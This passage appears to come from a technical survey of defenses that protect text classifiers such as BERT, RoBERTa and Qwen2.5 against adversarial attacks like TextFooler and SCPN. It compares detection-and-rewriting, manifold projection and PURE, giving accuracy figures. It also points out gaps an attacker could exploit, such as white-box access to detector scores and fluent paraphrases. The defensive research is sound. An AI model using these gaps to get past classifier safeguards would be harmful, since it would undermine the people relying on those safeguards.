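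If attacked texts are recognizable, a system can detect them and handle them separately. Wang and colleagues, who built the anomaly detector, put it in front of a BERT classifier. Texts that the detector passes go straight to the classifier. The system rewrites each suspect text in three ways, chosen at random from six that include translating it into another language and back, changing the tense, and swapping synonyms. It then averages the classifier's predictions over the three versions. The table gives accuracies in percent for one-sentence reviews (MR) and long reviews (IMDB).

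| Defense | MR, clean | MR, TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 16.7 | 92.4 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.4 | 35.2 | 92.2 | 34.3 |
| SAFER | 79.0 | 55.3 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Detecting and rewriting | 87.0 | 66.8 | 92.5 | 90.3 |

The rewriting doesn't have to make a text more natural to work. One of the paper's examples inserts adverbs to produce "You profoundly wonder why enough aside wasn't just a music video". Attacked texts often lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, so almost any further change may move them back. SAFER also averages over altered copies, and it did nearly as well on long reviews without a detector. The detector mainly protects accuracy on ordinary text. Without it, rewriting every text would raise accuracy under attack by 5 to 7 points but lower accuracy on ordinary text by 1 to 3 points.

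An attacker who could see the detector's score would probably do better than the table suggests. In the earlier experiment that required TextFooler's texts to pass the detector, the attack still succeeded against 35.2% of the short reviews that BERT had labeled correctly. The system sends such texts straight to the classifier, so accuracy could fall to about $86.4\times(1-0.352)=56\%$. The drop might be somewhat smaller because the defended classifier also trains on rewritten texts. Wang and colleagues didn't test white-box attacks, and each attack had its own detector, so the system was apparently set up in advance for the kind of edit it would face.

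The defense helped less against SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences. It raised accuracy on short reviews from 64.2% to 74.3%, recovering less than half of the accuracy lost to the attack, compared with 72% for TextFooler. The detector caught nearly all of SCPN's texts, so missed detections don't explain the difference. Some paraphrases had lost the original meaning, which rewriting can't restore. More fluent attacks would probably also be harder to detect, since rewrites by GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B have passed a perplexity filter.

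### Moving embeddings back to the manifold

Nguyen and Luu's manifold defense needs no detector because it moves every text's embedding to the learned manifold. With RoBERTa on IMDB, it raised accuracy from 1.0% to 66.8% under TextFooler and from 0.1% to 51.6% under BERT-Attack, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93.2%. SAFER reached 47.1% and 40.6% under the same attacks.

That 66.8% isn't comparable to the detector's matching figure on short reviews, because Nguyen and Luu allowed the attacker to change at most 10% of the words on IMDB and limited the number of queries. Even for the same defense, SAFER with BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, Wang and colleagues report 88.1% and Nguyen and Luu report 39.1%.

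Noise from the defense's random sampling probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Nguyen and Luu also tried a generator designed for a single connected manifold instead of separate clusters. The system still sampled at random, but RoBERTa's accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 51.6% to 2.9%, and BERT's from 33.7% to 4.3%.

The separate clusters may help for a less welcome reason, by giving the attacker little feedback, as a low temperature does. An edit that leaves a text in the same cluster may barely change the classifier's input, and so barely change its confidence. All three attacks in the test were black-box, so a white-box attack on the whole system would be a useful check. Projection should do little against a fluent text whose embedding is already on the manifold but on the wrong side of the boundary.

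### A defense that never sees an attack

A classifier that trains only on ordinary text can't learn to spot an attack's edits. PURE, the 2025 method by Wang, Xiao and colleagues that removes each text's dominant direction, therefore avoids that shortcut. If $X$ is the matrix of token vectors from the last layer, with one row per token, and $v_1$ is the dominant direction, the step is

$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

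If a text had two tokens with vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the dominant direction would be horizontal, and removing it would leave $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. This removes the direction the tokens share and keeps their difference. Very common words tend to lie along the dominant direction, and removing it is meant to deprive an attacker of an easy way to shift the whole text's representation. PURE then combines the token vectors using a form of attention that has no trainable parameters.

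On one-sentence film reviews, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. In the same paper, the benefit of adding adversarial examples to the training data leveled off at three or four per text. No amount tested, up to four per text, matched PURE when results were averaged over three attacks.

Removing the dominant direction doesn't account for all of PURE's gain. That step alone raised accuracy under TextFooler to only 10.3%, and the attention step alone raised it to 16.1%. PURE also estimates the direction with a randomized method, and computing it exactly lowered accuracy under attack from 30.4% to 24.5%. Part of the gain may therefore come from noise that hinders the attacker's search.

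PURE also worked less well on a version of Qwen2.5, a newer language model, with under a billion parameters. Accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under the two other attacks didn't improve. Removing three directions instead of one raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five raised it almost no further and reduced clean accuracy to 87.6%, compared with 93.5% without PURE. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that in such models an attack's effect spreads over several directions, some of which also carry information the classifier needs.
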